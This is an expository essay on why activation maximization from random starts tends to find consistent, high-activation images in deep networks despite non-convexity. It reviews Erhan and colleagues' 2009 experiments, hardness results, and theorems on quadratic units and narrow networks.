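# Why activation maximization from random starts works in deep networks although unit activations are non-convex

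## What activation maximization does and why its success needs explaining

An artificial neural network for images is a chain of layers, each made of many units. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it. A unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training on a large collection of images sets the weights. Nobody decides by hand what a unit will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training.

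One way to learn what a unit detects is to run photographs through the network and see which ones excite it most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, it is unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Activation maximization builds an image instead. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the chosen unit's response, while the trained weights stay fixed. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and found that most random starts led to roughly the same clear pattern. Optimization theory gives no reason to expect such agreement when the function being maximized is non-convex.

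### The search, and the one case with an exact answer

Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values; a 28 × 28 grey-scale picture is a list of 784 numbers. Let h(x), a single number, be the activation of the chosen unit. Erhan and colleagues take h to be the sum that the unit computes before applying its nonlinear function. If that function always increases, as the S-shaped sigmoid does, using the sum doesn't change which image is best, and it avoids the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is almost zero. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the image, the unit may also be a channel, meaning all the copies of one neuron across positions, with their activations combined into one number. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, come from maximizing channels.

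The input gradient ∇h(x) is a list as long as x. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation changes when the corresponding pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients for training, supplies this one too; the only difference is that the derivative is with respect to the pixels and the weights are held fixed. One step of the search is then

x ← x + η∇h(x),

where η is a small positive number, the step size. After each step Erhan and colleagues rescale the image to a fixed length ρ, the average length of the images in the dataset, where length ‖x‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They start from an image whose pixels are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and they stop when the activation no longer rises by much.

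The rescaling matters, as a unit in the first layer shows. Its activation is h(x) = w·x, the sum of each pixel times its weight (a bias would add the same constant for every image, so it can be left out). Doubling the contrast of the image doubles the activation, so without a limit on the image's length, no image maximizes it.

With the length fixed at ρ, this first-layer problem has an exact solution. The product w·x equals ‖w‖ρ times the cosine of the angle between w and x, which is largest when x points in the same direction as w. The best image is therefore ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's filter, or weights, shown as a picture at the permitted contrast.

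Gradient ascent finds this image easily. The gradient of w·x is w for every x, so each step adds a little of the filter to the image, and rescaling shrinks whatever else was there. For example, with two pixels, let w = (3, 4), ρ = 10 and η = 1, and start from x = (10, 0), where the activation is 30. The first step gives (13, 4), which rescales to about (9.6, 2.9) and raises the activation to 40.4. The next two steps raise it to 45.6 and 48.0, and the images converge to (6, 8), where the activation is 50. Any other start would also lead there, except (−6, −8), the exact opposite of the filter, where rescaling undoes small steps.

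This argument fails when one hidden layer is added. Suppose the unit takes a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, h(x) = Σ vᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where σ is the nonlinear function. Its gradient, which Erhan and colleagues write out for the sigmoid, is Σ vᵢσ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ. This is still a weighted sum of the first-layer filters wᵢ, but its coefficients now depend on x. Gradient ascent from two different starting points therefore begins in different directions, and nothing so far implies that the two runs will end at the same point.

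### What "non-convex" takes away

There is a class of maximization problems in which starts do not matter. Two conditions define it. The set of permitted inputs must be convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The function must be concave: along such a line its value never falls below a straight interpolation between the values at the two ends, so that its graph bulges upward like a dome. (Textbooks usually state this for minimization, with a convex, bowl-shaped function. Turning the graph upside down gives the version used here.)

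When the activation h is concave and the set of permitted inputs is convex, every local maximum is a global one. eCampusOntario's *Local and Global Optima in Convex Optimization* proves the equivalent result for minimization. An input x* is a local maximum if no nearby permitted input has a higher activation. If a more distant permitted input y did, every point on the line from x* to y would also be permitted, because the set is convex. Because h is concave, the activation a fraction θ of the way to y would be at least h(x*) + θ(h(y) − h(x*)), which exceeds h(x*) for any θ above 0, however small. Some inputs right beside x* would then have higher activations, so x* could not be a local maximum.

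A deep unit's activation is not a concave function of the input, so nothing guarantees that a local maximum is the global one. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) gives a sufficient condition for a network's output to be convex in its input: all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and every nonlinear function is convex and never decreases. The most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets the second requirement. Ordinary training does not enforce the first, and trained networks mix positive and negative weights. Even a convex activation would not help, because convexity guarantees that every local minimum is global, and activation maximization needs that guarantee for maxima. To get a concave function, one would have to build a convex network and flip the sign of its output. When the literature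 on activation maximization calls the problem "non-convex", it means that the whole optimization problem lies outside the class where every local optimum is global, because the activation is not concave.

A network with one input and four hidden ReLU units is enough to show the harm. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let

h(x) = 2r(x) − 3r(x − 2) + 3r(x − 5) − 3r(x − 8)

for x between 0 and 10. Going from left to right, the activation climbs to 4 at x = 2, drops to 1 at x = 5, climbs to 7 at x = 8 and sinks to 5 at the right edge. There are two local maxima, at 2 and at 8. Ascent in small steps from any point left of 5 ends at the lower peak, and from any point right of 5 at the higher one. The set of starts that lead to a given local maximum is its basin, so here each peak has a basin that covers half the range, and half of all random starts finish at 4 when 7 was available.

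If the corners of this graph were rounded slightly, as a smooth nonlinearity would do, the slope would be zero at both peaks and at the valley floor between them. Inputs where the gradient is zero along every permitted direction are critical points. With two or more input variables, a critical point can also be a saddle, where the activation rises in some directions and falls in others, as height does at a mountain pass. Gradient ascent that exactly follows the middle of the valley leading up to the pass stalls there. A random start almost never falls on that line, but the ascent can still spend a long time near the saddle.

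The permitted set is not convex either. The images of length ρ form a sphere, the surface of a ball, and the straight line between two of them passes through the interior, where images are shorter. eCampusOntario's *Convex Optimization Problems* accordingly allows an equality constraint only if it is affine, meaning that it describes a flat set. This causes no problem for the first-layer unit, because the best image in the whole ball lies on the surface anyway, but it can for other functions. For example, −x₁² is concave, yet on a circle it has two separate maxima, at the top and bottom, which are photographic negatives of each other.

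A non-convex problem is not necessarily hard, but maximizing a unit's activation is hard for networks in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof encodes a graph problem as a network. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the problem is to decide whether one can pick a node of each colour so that every two picked nodes share an edge. The corresponding network has k inputs, and its maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a choice exists and at least 1 less if it does not. With five colours, that is 15 against at most 14. Subtracting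 14 from the output makes the maximum 1 if the choice exists and at most 0 otherwise, so even a very crude estimate of the maximum would solve the graph problem.

The problem remains hard when inputs are limited to a bounded region. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard for proving that something never happens) to decide whether a unit with one hidden layer stays below a given threshold on a region such as a ball or a cube. These theorems concern the worst network of a given size, and the weights in the graph construction were designed by hand rather than learned from images, so trained networks could still be easy. But the theorems do mean that gradient ascent alone cannot explain the method's success, and that an explanation must also involve the particular networks, the starting points or the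 standard of success.

The method has changed little since then. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still call the task "in general, a non-convex optimization problem", the phrase used in 2009, and still approach it by following the gradient with the weights frozen. They apply this to four image networks of about 4 to 86 million parameters, for a fixed 1,000 steps, with some additions that keep the images smooth. They also remark that the optimization becomes harder as models grow, especially in large vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Other recent work uses the same kind of search to maximize different targets. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and maximizes features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the first. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the procedure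 to directions in a layer's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse".

### Three things that "works" can mean

People who say that activation maximization works may mean any of three separate things: that the final image activates the unit strongly, that different starts end at the same image, or that a person can recognise something in the image.

Ascent can reach a high activation without producing a recognisable image. The clearest example is a first-layer unit with random, untrained weights. Ascent from every start reaches the same image, which has the highest activation possible for an image of that length, but the image is noise because the filter is noise. Plain ascent can also produce unrecognisable images in trained deep networks. Nguyen and colleagues show an image obtained this way for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a standard image classifier. The unit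 responds strongly and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees high-frequency speckle. *Feature Visualization* reports the same outcome in another network, even when the step size is carefully tuned.

Different starts can also reach high activation without producing similar images. The circle with its two opposite maxima is a toy example. *Feature Visualization* gives a real one, a unit that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies, so we cannot infer from a high activation which kind of image a given start will reach.

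Agreement between runs does not guarantee that the peak they reach is high. If all the starts in the four-unit example fell between 0 and 4, every run would end at the lower peak and the experimenter would see perfect consistency. Random starting images can be confined in a similar way. Two images with independent pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 share the same average grey, and in high dimension the angle between them is close to 41 degrees, compared with about 90 for noise centred on zero. Starts of the kind that Erhan and colleagues used therefore sample only a limited part of the sphere, and their agreement is evidence about the basins in that part.

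A recognisable image does not necessarily activate the unit strongly. A photograph is recognisable however the unit responds to it. So is nearly any image found by searching only the outputs of a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that when the search uses such a learned model, it may be unclear what in the result came from the unit and what came from the model.

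The true maximum of a deep unit is generally unknown, so in practice researchers judge whether an activation is high by comparing it with those reached from other starts or produced by the best photographs in a dataset. The comparison is fair only between images of the same vector length. Zhu and Cangelosi put no limit on length in their objective, and neither do Nguyen and colleagues in the basic form of theirs, so the activation reached can depend on how many steps the experimenter allows.

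Explanations disagree about how many maxima there are. If a unit's activation had a single peak on the sphere, that would explain both why runs reach high activation and why they agree with each other. If it had thousands of peaks of nearly the same height, almost any run would score well, but the agreement between runs would need a separate explanation. Explanations also disagree about whether the good behaviour comes from the architecture alone (width, depth or the type of nonlinearity) or from training. Testing a network with random weights is one of the most direct ways to distinguish the two, because the behaviour should persist there if it comes from the architecture and disappear if it comes from training.

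Image priors, which push the search towards natural-looking images, complicate the explanation. *Feature Visualization* classes the 2009 method as minimally regularized, with little more than the fixed length of the input vector to guide it, yet the method produced clear patterns. In the larger networks that came later, plain ascent produces speckle, and the well-known clear pictures all relied on image priors. It is therefore doubtful that one explanation can cover both cases.

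## The 2009 experiments and the claim of a single dominant peak

When Erhan and colleagues began their work, researchers often displayed a network's first-layer weights as images but had few ways to look at the layers above. Erhan and colleagues used activation maximization to visualize those layers, and they compared different starting points only to check the method's robustness. The result surprised them so much that their introduction presents it as the main experimental finding. They write that an internal unit's response, as a function of the image, "appears to be unimodal", meaning it has a single peak.

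### The networks and the images

The 2009 experiments used two kinds of network, both from a period when researchers trained deep networks one layer at a time and, at first, without labels. The first kind, the deep belief network, is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. It assigns a probability to every joint setting of its units, and training adjusts the weights to make the training data more probable. The hidden layer of the first machine then supplies the data for the second, and the hidden layer of the second supplies the data for the third. The finished stack is a generative model, so it can be run from the top down to generate new images.

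The second kind, the stacked denoising autoencoder, learns by repairing damaged data. Erhan and colleagues damaged each training image by setting a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels each to black or white with equal probability. A layer turns the damaged image x into a code, sigmoid(b + Wx), where W holds the weights and b the biases. It then uses the transpose of W to reconstruct an image from the code. Training reduces the difference between this reconstruction and the undamaged original. The codes then serve as data for the next layer.

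The experiments used two sets of images. The first was an enlarged version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It contained 2.5 million grey-scale images of 28 × 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending the originals. The second contained 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes, whitened to remove the correlations between pixels.

For the digits, Erhan and colleagues show results only from networks trained without labels, because they also wanted to draw samples from the deep belief network, which is no longer possible after training with labels. They report in their conclusion, without pictures, that the search also converges after training with labels and that the patterns again look more complicated in higher layers.

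### Nine starts for each unit

For every unit in the second and third layers, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. One step size worked for all the units of a layer. They did not limit pixel values, so the final image could contain values that no training image has. Forcing the pixels of the digit images to stay between 0 and 1 made the results worse.

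In the 2009 experiments, most random starts led to what the paper calls "roughly the same prominent input pattern", and the highest activations reached from different starts were quite close. The patterns were also fairly easy to interpret. Some third-layer units of the digit networks produced shapes like distorted digits. In the networks trained on photographs, gratings (parallel light and dark bars) appeared in the second layer of the deep belief network, and corners appeared in the second and third layers of the autoencoder.

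Erhan and colleagues published little evidence that runs from different random starts agree. They show all nine results only for third-layer units of the autoencoder, four units for each dataset, which makes 72 images in total. Their galleries cover more units, 36 per layer for the digits and 144 for the patches, but include only the best of nine runs for each unit, so readers can't tell whether the other eight gave the same pattern. They do not report the activations. They judged by eye whether two patterns were the same, and they give neither a count of the runs that agreed nor a measure of how far apart the images were. In the introduction they say they found the maximum consistently from all the starts tested, but in the results section they say they found it from most of them.

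Different starts could agree merely because the search drifts towards the same generic image for every unit. To rule this out, Erhan and colleagues also fed the best pattern for each unit to the other units and recorded all the responses in a grid, after rescaling them to discount units that respond to a great many patterns. The strongest responses lay on the diagonal, which shows each unit's response to its own pattern, so the patterns were mostly specific to their units. The test does not show that a unit has only one such pattern, because a unit that responds strongly to two unrelated patterns would produce an equally strong diagonal.

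### A single peak, luck, or one large basin

Erhan and colleagues leave two explanations open. Either they had been "consistently lucky", or the activations of units in these particular networks tend to have a single peak.

The second explanation is compatible with the activation being non-convex in the sense used so far, because a function can have one peak without being concave. A bell curve, for example, bulges upward in the middle but flattens into tails, where it lies below the straight line joining the tail to the summit, so it is not concave. Yet going uphill from any point leads to the same summit. If a deep unit's activation likewise has only one local maximum on the sphere of permitted images, and perhaps some saddles, then ascent in small steps from almost any start ends at that maximum, which is also the global one. That would explain the high activations and the agreement, but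 not why people can recognise the patterns.

Luck is an implausible explanation for the agreement between runs. If each unit had two basins of equal size, the chance that nine independent starts would all fall into the same basin would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 256, and the chance of this happening for all four units would be about 1 in 4 billion. Even if we allow up to one of the nine runs for each unit to end in the other basin, the chance for all four units is about 1 in 430,000.

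A third possibility is that a unit has many local maxima, one of which has a much larger basin than the rest. If that basin captures 90% of starts, at least eight of nine runs will end at the same peak about 77% of the time, and an experimenter would describe the outcome much as Erhan and colleagues did. Even if all nine runs agreed, the experimenter could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the other basins together capture no more than about 28% of starts.

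This possibility is more serious because all the runs began from pixels between 0 and 1, and so sampled only a limited part of the sphere. One basin could cover most of that part while others fill the rest of the sphere. Starting from noise centred on zero, from photographs or from the negatives of the earlier starts would have been a much stronger test of the one-peak explanation. The 2009 runs support only the weaker claim that one basin dominates for this kind of start.

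### Peaks and ridges

Runs that produced "roughly the same pattern" may also have reached different points. Erhan and colleagues mention that some units in the networks trained on patches have characteristics associated with complex cells. These neurons in the early visual system respond to bars of a certain orientation and spacing, largely regardless of exactly where the light and dark bars fall. The images that most excite such a unit form a continuous family, so its activation has a ridge rather than an isolated peak.

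A standard simplified model of a complex cell shows how gradient ascent behaves on a ridge. Let a and b be two gratings of length 1, identical except that b is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and let

h(x) = (a·x)² + (b·x)².

The gradient is 2(a·x)a + 2(b·x)b. A step of size η multiplies the amounts of a and b in the image by the same factor, 1 + 2η, and leaves the rest unchanged; rescaling then shrinks the whole image. After many steps only a mixture of a and b remains, in the same proportions as in the starting image. Every run reaches the same activation, ρ², but the bars end up in different places. Two of the resulting images can be a quarter of a cycle apart, and so uncorrelated pixel by pixel, yet anyone who looks at them would say that the unit detects one kind of grating.

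Such a ridge explains the success of ascent almost as well as a single peak does, because no start ends at a poor local maximum. But it shows that finding similar-looking images with nearly equal activations does not prove there is a unique best image.

Runs from random starts can also mislead in the opposite way, by producing similar images although the unit responds strongly to many others. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) reports this for VGG-19, a network that classifies photographs. The study mapped the set of strongly activating images as exhaustively as possible and found that even units in fairly low layers tolerate a remarkable range of changes, which repeated runs from random starts had not revealed. Some units tolerated small smooth distortions of their preferred feature, and others responded to a periodic texture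 regardless of its phase, as complex cells do. This is direct evidence against inferring a single peak from runs that agree, though the network was much larger than those of 2009 and was trained on different data.

Erhan soon turned to these families of images. Microsoft Research's *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training* (2010), the abstract of a talk he gave, describes work in progress on tools for visualizing the "invariance manifold" of upper-layer units, the family of images across which a unit's response stays much the same. The stated aim was to learn what higher layers ignore and to compare ways of training them, and the abstract does not repeat the claim that the peak is unique. Others came to regard the single best image as incomplete. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford web page that cites the 2009 report, shows the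 optimal stimulus of a typical unit beside a picture of the directions in which its response is invariant, to illustrate how much the optimum alone leaves out. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) criticizes feature visualization in general for the same reason, and proposes a gradient-free search to map the invariances of artificial and biological units.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

The 2009 report's strongest theoretical support for a single peak comes from comparing activation maximization with sampling. A deep belief network can generate images as well as take them in, so another way to find out what a unit represents is to hold it on and see which images the network produces. Erhan and colleagues fixed the unit at 1, let the top two layers repeatedly update each other at random, and passed the result down to the pixels after every 100 rounds. They then asked when the average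 of these samples would match the image found by activation maximization.

Write h = 1 for the event that the unit is on. The network determines p(h = 1 | x), the probability that the unit is on given the image x, and this probability rises whenever the activation rises. The image with the highest activation is therefore also the one that makes h = 1 most probable. (For layers above the first this holds only approximately, because the exact probability is too expensive to compute and the unit's output stands in for it.) By Bayes' rule,

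p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x).

Here p(x | h = 1) is the distribution of images that the network generates with the unit held on, p(x) is the overall distribution of images it generates, and p(h = 1) is how often the unit is on. Because p(h = 1) is the same for every image, maximizing the activation means maximizing the ratio p(x | h = 1)/p(x). The goal is therefore to find the image whose frequency increases by the largest factor when the unit is on.

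Suppose that every image generated with the unit on is the same image, x⁺. The numerator is then zero for every other image, and so is the probability that the unit is on, so the maximizer must be x⁺. The average of the samples is also x⁺, so the two methods agree. Erhan and colleagues add that the methods should still give very similar results if p(x | h = 1) is merely concentrated enough around x⁺ compared with p(x).

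The comparison with p(x) can change which image maximizes the activation. Suppose a unit is on 1% of the time and, when it is on, the network generates image A 90% of the time and image B 10% of the time. If A makes up 2% of all generated images and B makes up 0.1%, then p(h = 1 | A) is 0.9 × 0.01/0.02 = 0.45 and p(h = 1 | B) is 0.1 × 0.01/0.001 = 1. Activation maximization would produce B, although sampling with the unit on would usually produce A.

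The argument so far identifies the best image but does not show how gradient ascent reaches it. In the extreme case, the probability is zero everywhere except at x⁺, so a random start has no slope to follow. Ascent works in a less extreme case, where a single input variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 10 overall, and a narrower one with mean 3 and variance 1 when the unit is on. The logarithm of the ratio is then a constant minus (x − 3)²/2 plus x²/20, and its slope is 3 − 0.9x. The slope is positive below x = 10/3 and negative above it, so ascent from any start ends at 10/3. This peak lies slightly beyond the typical value of 3, on the side where inputs are rarer overall. If the values with the unit on formed two clumps instead, around 3 and −3, the ratio would have two peaks, and the one ascent reached would depend on the start.

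In this form the one-peak explanation is quite plausible. Each unit comes to stand for one kind of image, the images of that kind form a single clump that is tight compared with the data as a whole, and the unit's activation therefore rises towards that clump from all sides. Nothing in it requires the activation to be concave or the network to be simple. (The report also contains a different idea, that a second-layer unit responds almost linearly while the units below it stay off the flat parts of their sigmoids.)

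Erhan and colleagues doubted the assumption, writing that it is easy to imagine it failing because of the network's nonlinearities. Their pictures give a reason to think it did fail. The samples, and often their averages, looked like whole training examples, whereas activation maximization gave images that looked more like parts. With full concentration at one image, the two methods should have given the same result. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe the unit more accurately, because many other units also contribute to a sampled image. The formula allows this difference, since dividing by p(x) favours images that are rare overall, but then the match between the methods no longer supports the idea that everything is concentrated at one image.

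The samples also show how concentrated the images were. In the deep belief network trained on patches, the samples from each second-layer unit all showed roughly one pattern. For the digits, each unit's samples showed one or two patterns, and their average sometimes looked like two digits laid on top of each other. The ratio could have two peaks for a unit whose samples show two patterns.

Two more gaps separate the argument from the experiments. First, Erhan and colleagues make the argument for deep belief networks, but the nine-start comparisons they print come from the autoencoder, which offers no direct way to sample images with one unit held on. They note that the denoising autoencoder's training criterion is related to the likelihood of a generative model, so something similar might hold there, but they do not extend the argument to autoencoders. Second, the digit models treat each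 pixel's value as the probability that the pixel is black, which only makes sense between 0 and 1. The search worked better when it could leave that range, and in the region where it ended, p(x) has no meaning and Bayes' rule does not apply.

### Simple data, and the failure on larger patches

When Erhan and colleagues moved from 12 × 12 pixel patches to 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer converged to a single optimum. With one unit held on, sampling from the network now produced many different kinds of image, and their average was no longer interpretable. The report gives no further details, such as how many optima the runs found, how much their activations differed, or which of the two kinds of network was involved.

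Erhan and colleagues suggested that the methods may have worked because digits and very small patches are relatively simple distributions to model. They thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images get larger, but they hoped that convolutional networks would make good visualizations possible again.

The simple-data explanation fits the argument from Bayes' rule because it explains why the images that turn a unit on should form one clump. A 12 × 12 patch has room for little more than an edge, a corner or a bit of texture. A larger patch can contain several of these in many arrangements, and if there are too few units for all the arrangements, some units will have to respond to several unrelated ones. Each of those arrangements would add a clump, and potentially a peak. Sampling and maximization also failed together. If the agreement between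 starts had depended only on an accident of the search, there would be no reason for the samples to split into many kinds at the same time.

Most starts agreed for digit images, which have 784 pixels, but the search failed for 20 × 20 patches, which have only 400. The number of pixels therefore cannot be the whole explanation. We would expect this result if the variety of the images matters more than their size.

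Still, this is one comparison, and more than the data changed. A network for larger patches has more input weights and may have learned its harder task less well, so its units' behavior may reflect poor training rather than more complicated data. The step size and the number of steps may also have suited the smaller patches better. The report contains no experiment that isolates the effect of the data by training networks of the same shape on image sets of the same size but different variety, and counting the distinct optima the runs reach.

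If the simple-data explanation is right, the agreement found in 2009 was specific to small networks trained on simple images, and it should weaken in networks trained on full photographs. The failure on larger patches is also a problem for any explanation based only on the form of the network, because the same general kind of network processed both patch sizes. Such an explanation has to identify something else that changed when the patches grew by eight pixels on a side, such as the number of units relative to the number of pixels.

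## Network structures that rule out poor local maxima

Some unit activations are non-convex but still easy to maximize, because the network's structure rules out poor local maxima. Proofs exist for two cases, one in which the activation is a quadratic function of the image and one in which no layer has more units than the layer before it. Neither proof depends on how the weights were obtained, so both cover untrained networks as well as trained ones. The networks of 2009 belonged to neither class, so these proofs do not explain their high activations.

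### Quadratic units

Let h(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each pixel. This function is a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixel values. A network with one hidden layer and a squaring nonlinearity computes such a function, because its output Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x)² equals xᵀAx with A = Σ vᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ, whatever the signs of the weights vᵢ. The model of a complex cell in the previous section is the case of two filters, each with weight 1.

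The gradient is 2Ax. On the sphere of images of length ρ, x is a critical point when the gradient has no component along the surface, which means that Ax = λx for some number λ. Such an x is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, and the activation there is λρ².

Suppose that x is a critical point whose λ is smaller than λ₁, the largest eigenvalue. Let u be an eigenvector for λ₁, also of length ρ. It is at right angles to x, because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues always are. Now turn x towards u by a small angle t. The new image, x cos t + u sin t, still has length ρ, and its activation is

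ρ²(λ cos²t + λ₁ sin²t) = λρ² + (λ₁ − λ)ρ² sin²t.

This exceeds λρ² for any small t other than 0, so x is not a local maximum. It is a saddle if A also has an eigenvalue below λ, and otherwise a global minimum. Every local maximum therefore has activation λ₁ρ² and is a global maximum. For a 28 × 28 image and a matrix whose 784 eigenvalues all differ, the activation has 1,568 critical points on the sphere, of which 1,564 are saddles, two are minima and two are maxima.

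Gradient ascent finds a maximum quickly unless the largest eigenvalues are close together. Take A = diag(3, 1), so that h(x) = 3x₁² + x₂², and a step size of ½. Each step replaces x by (I + A)x, which multiplies the first component by 4 and the second by 2. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the first component to the second, so this ratio doubles at every step. A run that starts at a ratio of 0.1, close to the worst point on the circle, reaches 0.8 after three steps and about 102 after ten. With ρ = 1, the activation goes from 1.02 to 1.78 and then to 2.9998, against a maximum of 3. If A were diag(3, 2.9), the same change of ratio would take 274 steps, but the activation would never be more than 0.1 below the maximum.

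A quadratic unit has two maxima because an image and its photographic negative give it the same activation. Each run ends at the maximum that has a positive dot product with the starting image. Starts from noise centred on zero would split evenly between the two, but starts with pixels between 0 and 1, as Erhan and colleagues used, often would not. When the best pattern is scaled to length 1, its entries can sum to at most 28 for 784 pixels. If the sum is as little as 1.2 and the pattern is spread over many pixels, about 98% of these starts end at the same maximum. The runs would divide only if the pattern's light and dark parts nearly cancelled, as in a grating. A quadratic unit can thus produce both high activations and close agreement between runs without any contribution from the data.

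However, small changes to the function can break this result, as two examples on the unit circle show. Adding a linear term to x₁² gives x₁² + ½x₁, which has a local maximum of 1.5 at (1, 0) and another of 0.5 at (−1, 0). A second layer of squaring can give x₁⁴ + 0.9x₂⁴, which has local maxima of 1 on the x₁ axis and 0.9 on the x₂ axis. The 2009 networks used sigmoids and biases, so the theorem does not apply to them.

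### Layers that never widen

The second case allows many layers and ordinary nonlinear functions. Let the unit sit above k hidden layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_k, and let v be the list of its own incoming weights. Applying the chain rule layer by layer gives the input gradient as a product:

∇h(x) = W₁ᵀD₁ W₂ᵀD₂ ⋯ W_kᵀD_k v.

Each Dⱼ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the nonlinear function at the current inputs of layer j. Only these slopes depend on the image.

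This product cannot be zero if three conditions hold. The nonlinear function must have a positive slope everywhere, as the sigmoid does. No layer may have more units than the one before it, starting from the number of pixels. Each weight matrix must have full row rank, which means that no row is a combination of the other rows. Backpropagation computes the product from right to left, starting with the vector v, which is not zero. Multiplying by D_k rescales each entry by a positive number, so the result is not zero either. Multiplying by W_kᵀ adds up the rows of W_k with these entries as coefficients, and since the rows are independent, the sum cannot be zero. The same two steps repeat down to the pixels. The gradient is therefore non-zero at every image, so there can be no interior local maximum, because the gradient would have to be zero there.

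The width restriction is needed because a layer's rows can be linearly independent only if it has no more filters than inputs. If two filters for a three-pixel image are not multiples of each other, their weighted sum is zero only when both coefficients are zero. Three filters for a two-pixel image are always dependent, so some coefficients that are not all zero make them cancel, and the slopes at some image may equal those coefficients.

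Kuehn and Kuntz (2024) prove this result in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs* and show that weights chosen at random violate the rank condition with probability zero. They also show that when a layer is wider than the one before it, any image can be made a critical point by some choice of full-rank weights. One of their examples has a single input and two hidden units with the softplus function s(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of the ReLU. The activation 2s(x) − s(2x) has a peak of height 0.69 at x = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Such peaks do not depend on finely tuned weights, because a critical point with nonzero curvature in every direction survives any small enough change to the weights.

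A unit in a narrow network of this kind cannot respond more strongly to one image than to all the images around it. Kuehn and Kuntz quantify this limitation using a target function equal to the squared distance from a fixed image, which rises from 0 at the centre of a ball of radius r to r² at its edge. Any network without critical points differs from this target by at least r²/2 somewhere in the ball. The same bound holds for the negative of the target, which peaks at the fixed image, so these networks cannot contain a unit that detects one template by its closeness in pixel space. If activation maximization still ends at a definite image in such a network, it does so because the image's length is limited.

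### Connected regions and single peaks

A similar conclusion follows from the shape of superlevel sets, the sets of images with activation above a given level c, and this argument does not need the slopes to exist everywhere. Suppose an image x* is a strict local maximum, so its activation m is higher than that of every other nearby image, while a distant image y has an activation above m. On a small sphere around x*, the highest activation is below m. Let c be between that highest activation and m. The superlevel set then contains both x* and y, but every path between them crosses the sphere, where the activation is below c, so the set has at least two pieces. Therefore, if the superlevel set is connected for every c, there is no strict local maximum below the global one.

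Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that narrow networks have this property, although their subject is classification. The decision region of a class is the set of inputs on which the output for that class exceeds every other output. Their main theorem assumes that the widths never increase from the input to the last hidden layer, that the hidden layers' weight matrices have full rank, and that the nonlinear function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Under these assumptions, every decision region is open and connected, at any depth. The theorem puts no condition on the weights of the output layer, so it also covers a classifier whose two outputs are one unit's activation and the constant c. The decision region of the first output is then the set of images with an activation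 above c.

The proof works backwards from the last hidden layer. There, the points with activation above c are all the points on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a connected set. Undoing the nonlinear function keeps the set connected because the inverse is continuous. Undoing the weights also keeps it connected, because each point in the set comes from one input plus any movement in the directions that the layer ignores, and those movements form a connected set too. Repeating these steps for each layer shows that the set of images with activation above c is connected.

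The sigmoid fails the last assumption because its values stay between 0 and 1. The outputs of a sigmoid layer therefore lie inside a box, and the part of a connected set that lies inside a box can be disconnected. With one hidden layer, the set is a half-space, so the part inside the box is convex and therefore connected. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein prove a second theorem that covers the sigmoid for one hidden layer, and they leave the deeper case open. The second theorem could apply to the second-layer units in the 2009 evidence, which had one hidden layer below them, but the printed comparisons of nine starts are all for third-layer units, which had two.

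A theorem in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) fills part of this gap. It applies to networks with at least two inputs, any number of layers, and no hidden layer wider than the input. Their nonlinear function must be uniformly continuous and a uniform limit of continuous one-to-one functions, as the sigmoid and the ReLU both are. Such networks cannot even approximate a function that has a level set (the set of inputs where the function takes a given value) with a bounded piece. A strict local maximum is always surrounded by bounded pieces of level sets, as a summit is by contour lines on a map, so units in these networks have no strict local maximum anywhere in the space of images.

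The main part of the proof shows that when every weight matrix is invertible and the nonlinear function is one-to-one, the hidden layers together deform the input space without folding it. The output layer then cuts the deformed space with a flat sheet, and the cut runs to the edge of that space, which corresponds to infinity in the original space. A limit argument extends this to the remaining cases. Johnson also trained two small networks to separate a cluster of points from a ring around it. With six hidden layers of two units each, the boundary between the classes stayed open at one end, while a network with a single hidden layer of three units easily learned a closed loop.

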